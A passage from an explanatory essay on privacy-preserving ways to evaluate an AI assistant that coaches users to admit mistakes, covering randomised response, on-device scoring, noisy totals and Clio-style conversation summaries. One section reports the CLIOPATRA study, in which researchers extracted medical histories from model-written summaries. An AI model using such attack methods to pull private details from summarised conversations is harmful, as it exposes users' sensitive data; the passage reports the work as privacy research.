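If p is the true share of people who owned up, the share of "yes" reports is

q = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + p/2

so the company can recover the true share from p = 2q − ½. But the errors also halve the difference between groups. If 45% of coached users and 42% of the waiting list own up, the reports will show 47.5% and 46%. The company has to detect 1.5 points instead of 3, and by the earlier sample-size formula this takes just over 17,300 people per group instead of about 4,270.

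With fewer errors, the trial would need fewer people. If phones sent the true answer nine times out of ten, about 6,700 people per group would be enough, but ε would double to 2.2. If they sent it only six times out of ten, the trial would need nearly 109,000 per group.

Repeated reports weaken the protection, because the privacy parameters add up. If the phone reports on the same mistake five times, with new coin flips each time, the total is 5 × 1.1 = 5.5, and a set of answers can be as much as 3⁵ = 243 times as likely from someone who owned up as from someone who didn't. The majority of the five reports would be right about 90% of the time. The phone can prevent this by flipping the coins once and resending the same report.

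That solution doesn't work when users are asked about a new mistake every month, because each mistake has its own true answer. To keep the total privacy loss at 1.1 over five months, each report could use only 0.22, and detecting a 3-point difference in any one month would take over 360,000 people per group. A company with a few thousand users has to ask less often or accept weaker privacy.

Randomised response may also make answers more honest, since a single "no" doesn't prove anything against the person who gave it. But a user who wants to look good can still enter a false answer on her phone. The method is a poor fit for staged tests, because the coordinator has already seen what the user did. An outside evaluator could add errors to the results before passing them on, but users would have to trust the evaluator with their real results.

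### Scoring on the phone and reporting totals

Software on the user's phone could also do the scoring. It would go through her purchases or sound clips, send the company a single yes or no that is sometimes flipped at random, and delete the clips. Her husband's side of a quarrel would then never leave the phone, though the software would still have analysed it without his consent.

However, nobody could check the scores against the original material. If the software judges correctly 85% of the time whatever the true answer is, a 3-point difference would be measured as 2.1 points, and the study would need roughly twice as many people, even before the phone adds any errors to protect privacy. Because the software has to run on a device the user controls, a curious user might also find out what it counts, so this approach suits measures that users already know about.

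Reporting only group totals requires far fewer users than randomised response for the same precision. An outside body holds the individual results and tells the company, for example, that 175 of 500 coached users owned up. But totals can still reveal one person's result. If Ruth then withdraws her data and the new figure is 174 of 499, the company knows that she owned up.

The outside body can hide this by adding a small random error to each total. With the same ε of 1.1, a standard method typically adds an error of one or two people. In a group of 4,270, that is a few hundredths of a percentage point, far less than the ordinary sampling error. Randomised response adds an error to every answer, so it needs four times as many people, but it protects users even if nobody can be trusted with the real data. Adding the error only to the totals requires an outside body that keeps the individual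 results secure.

With any of these methods, the company can't tell Ruth whether she has become more honest. But the trial is meant to test the assistant, not Ruth, so the company only needs to know whether coached users as a group own up more often. It can learn that without a reliable result for any one of them.

### Summaries of conversations

The company may also want to know what happens in its users' conversations without staff reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses for this. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The software groups similar descriptions and discards groups that are too small. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a final model checks the summaries for private information. Sharma and colleagues used this tool for their study of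 Claude conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that identifying details could slip through several stages. They also warn about group privacy, since a summary can reveal something sensitive about a community without naming anyone in it. For example, a finding that members of one church seldom admit fault at work could harm all of them, including those who never used the assistant.

The protection depends on models following instructions and has no mathematical guarantee like the one for randomised response. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of the system, filled with artificial medical conversations and real ones from a public collection. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and were almost never wrong when they did. That share fell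 as the total number of conversations grew.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described measures it was exploring. An outside audit of data from a later project could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they describe. A determined attacker would have good reason to target the invented company's data, because someone in a bitter divorce might pay to learn what their spouse had confessed.

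Summaries are also hard to check. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes that later project, in which three outside groups each used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose their own questions but saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data.

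The invented company could use a similar tool to check how often its assistant gave advice about shops, so that an auditor wouldn't have to read most users' quarrels. But a category called "advice about money" might mix a question about being undercharged with one about a mortgage, and an auditor could only tell them apart by reading the conversations. The company could ask users at sign-up whether they would allow this.
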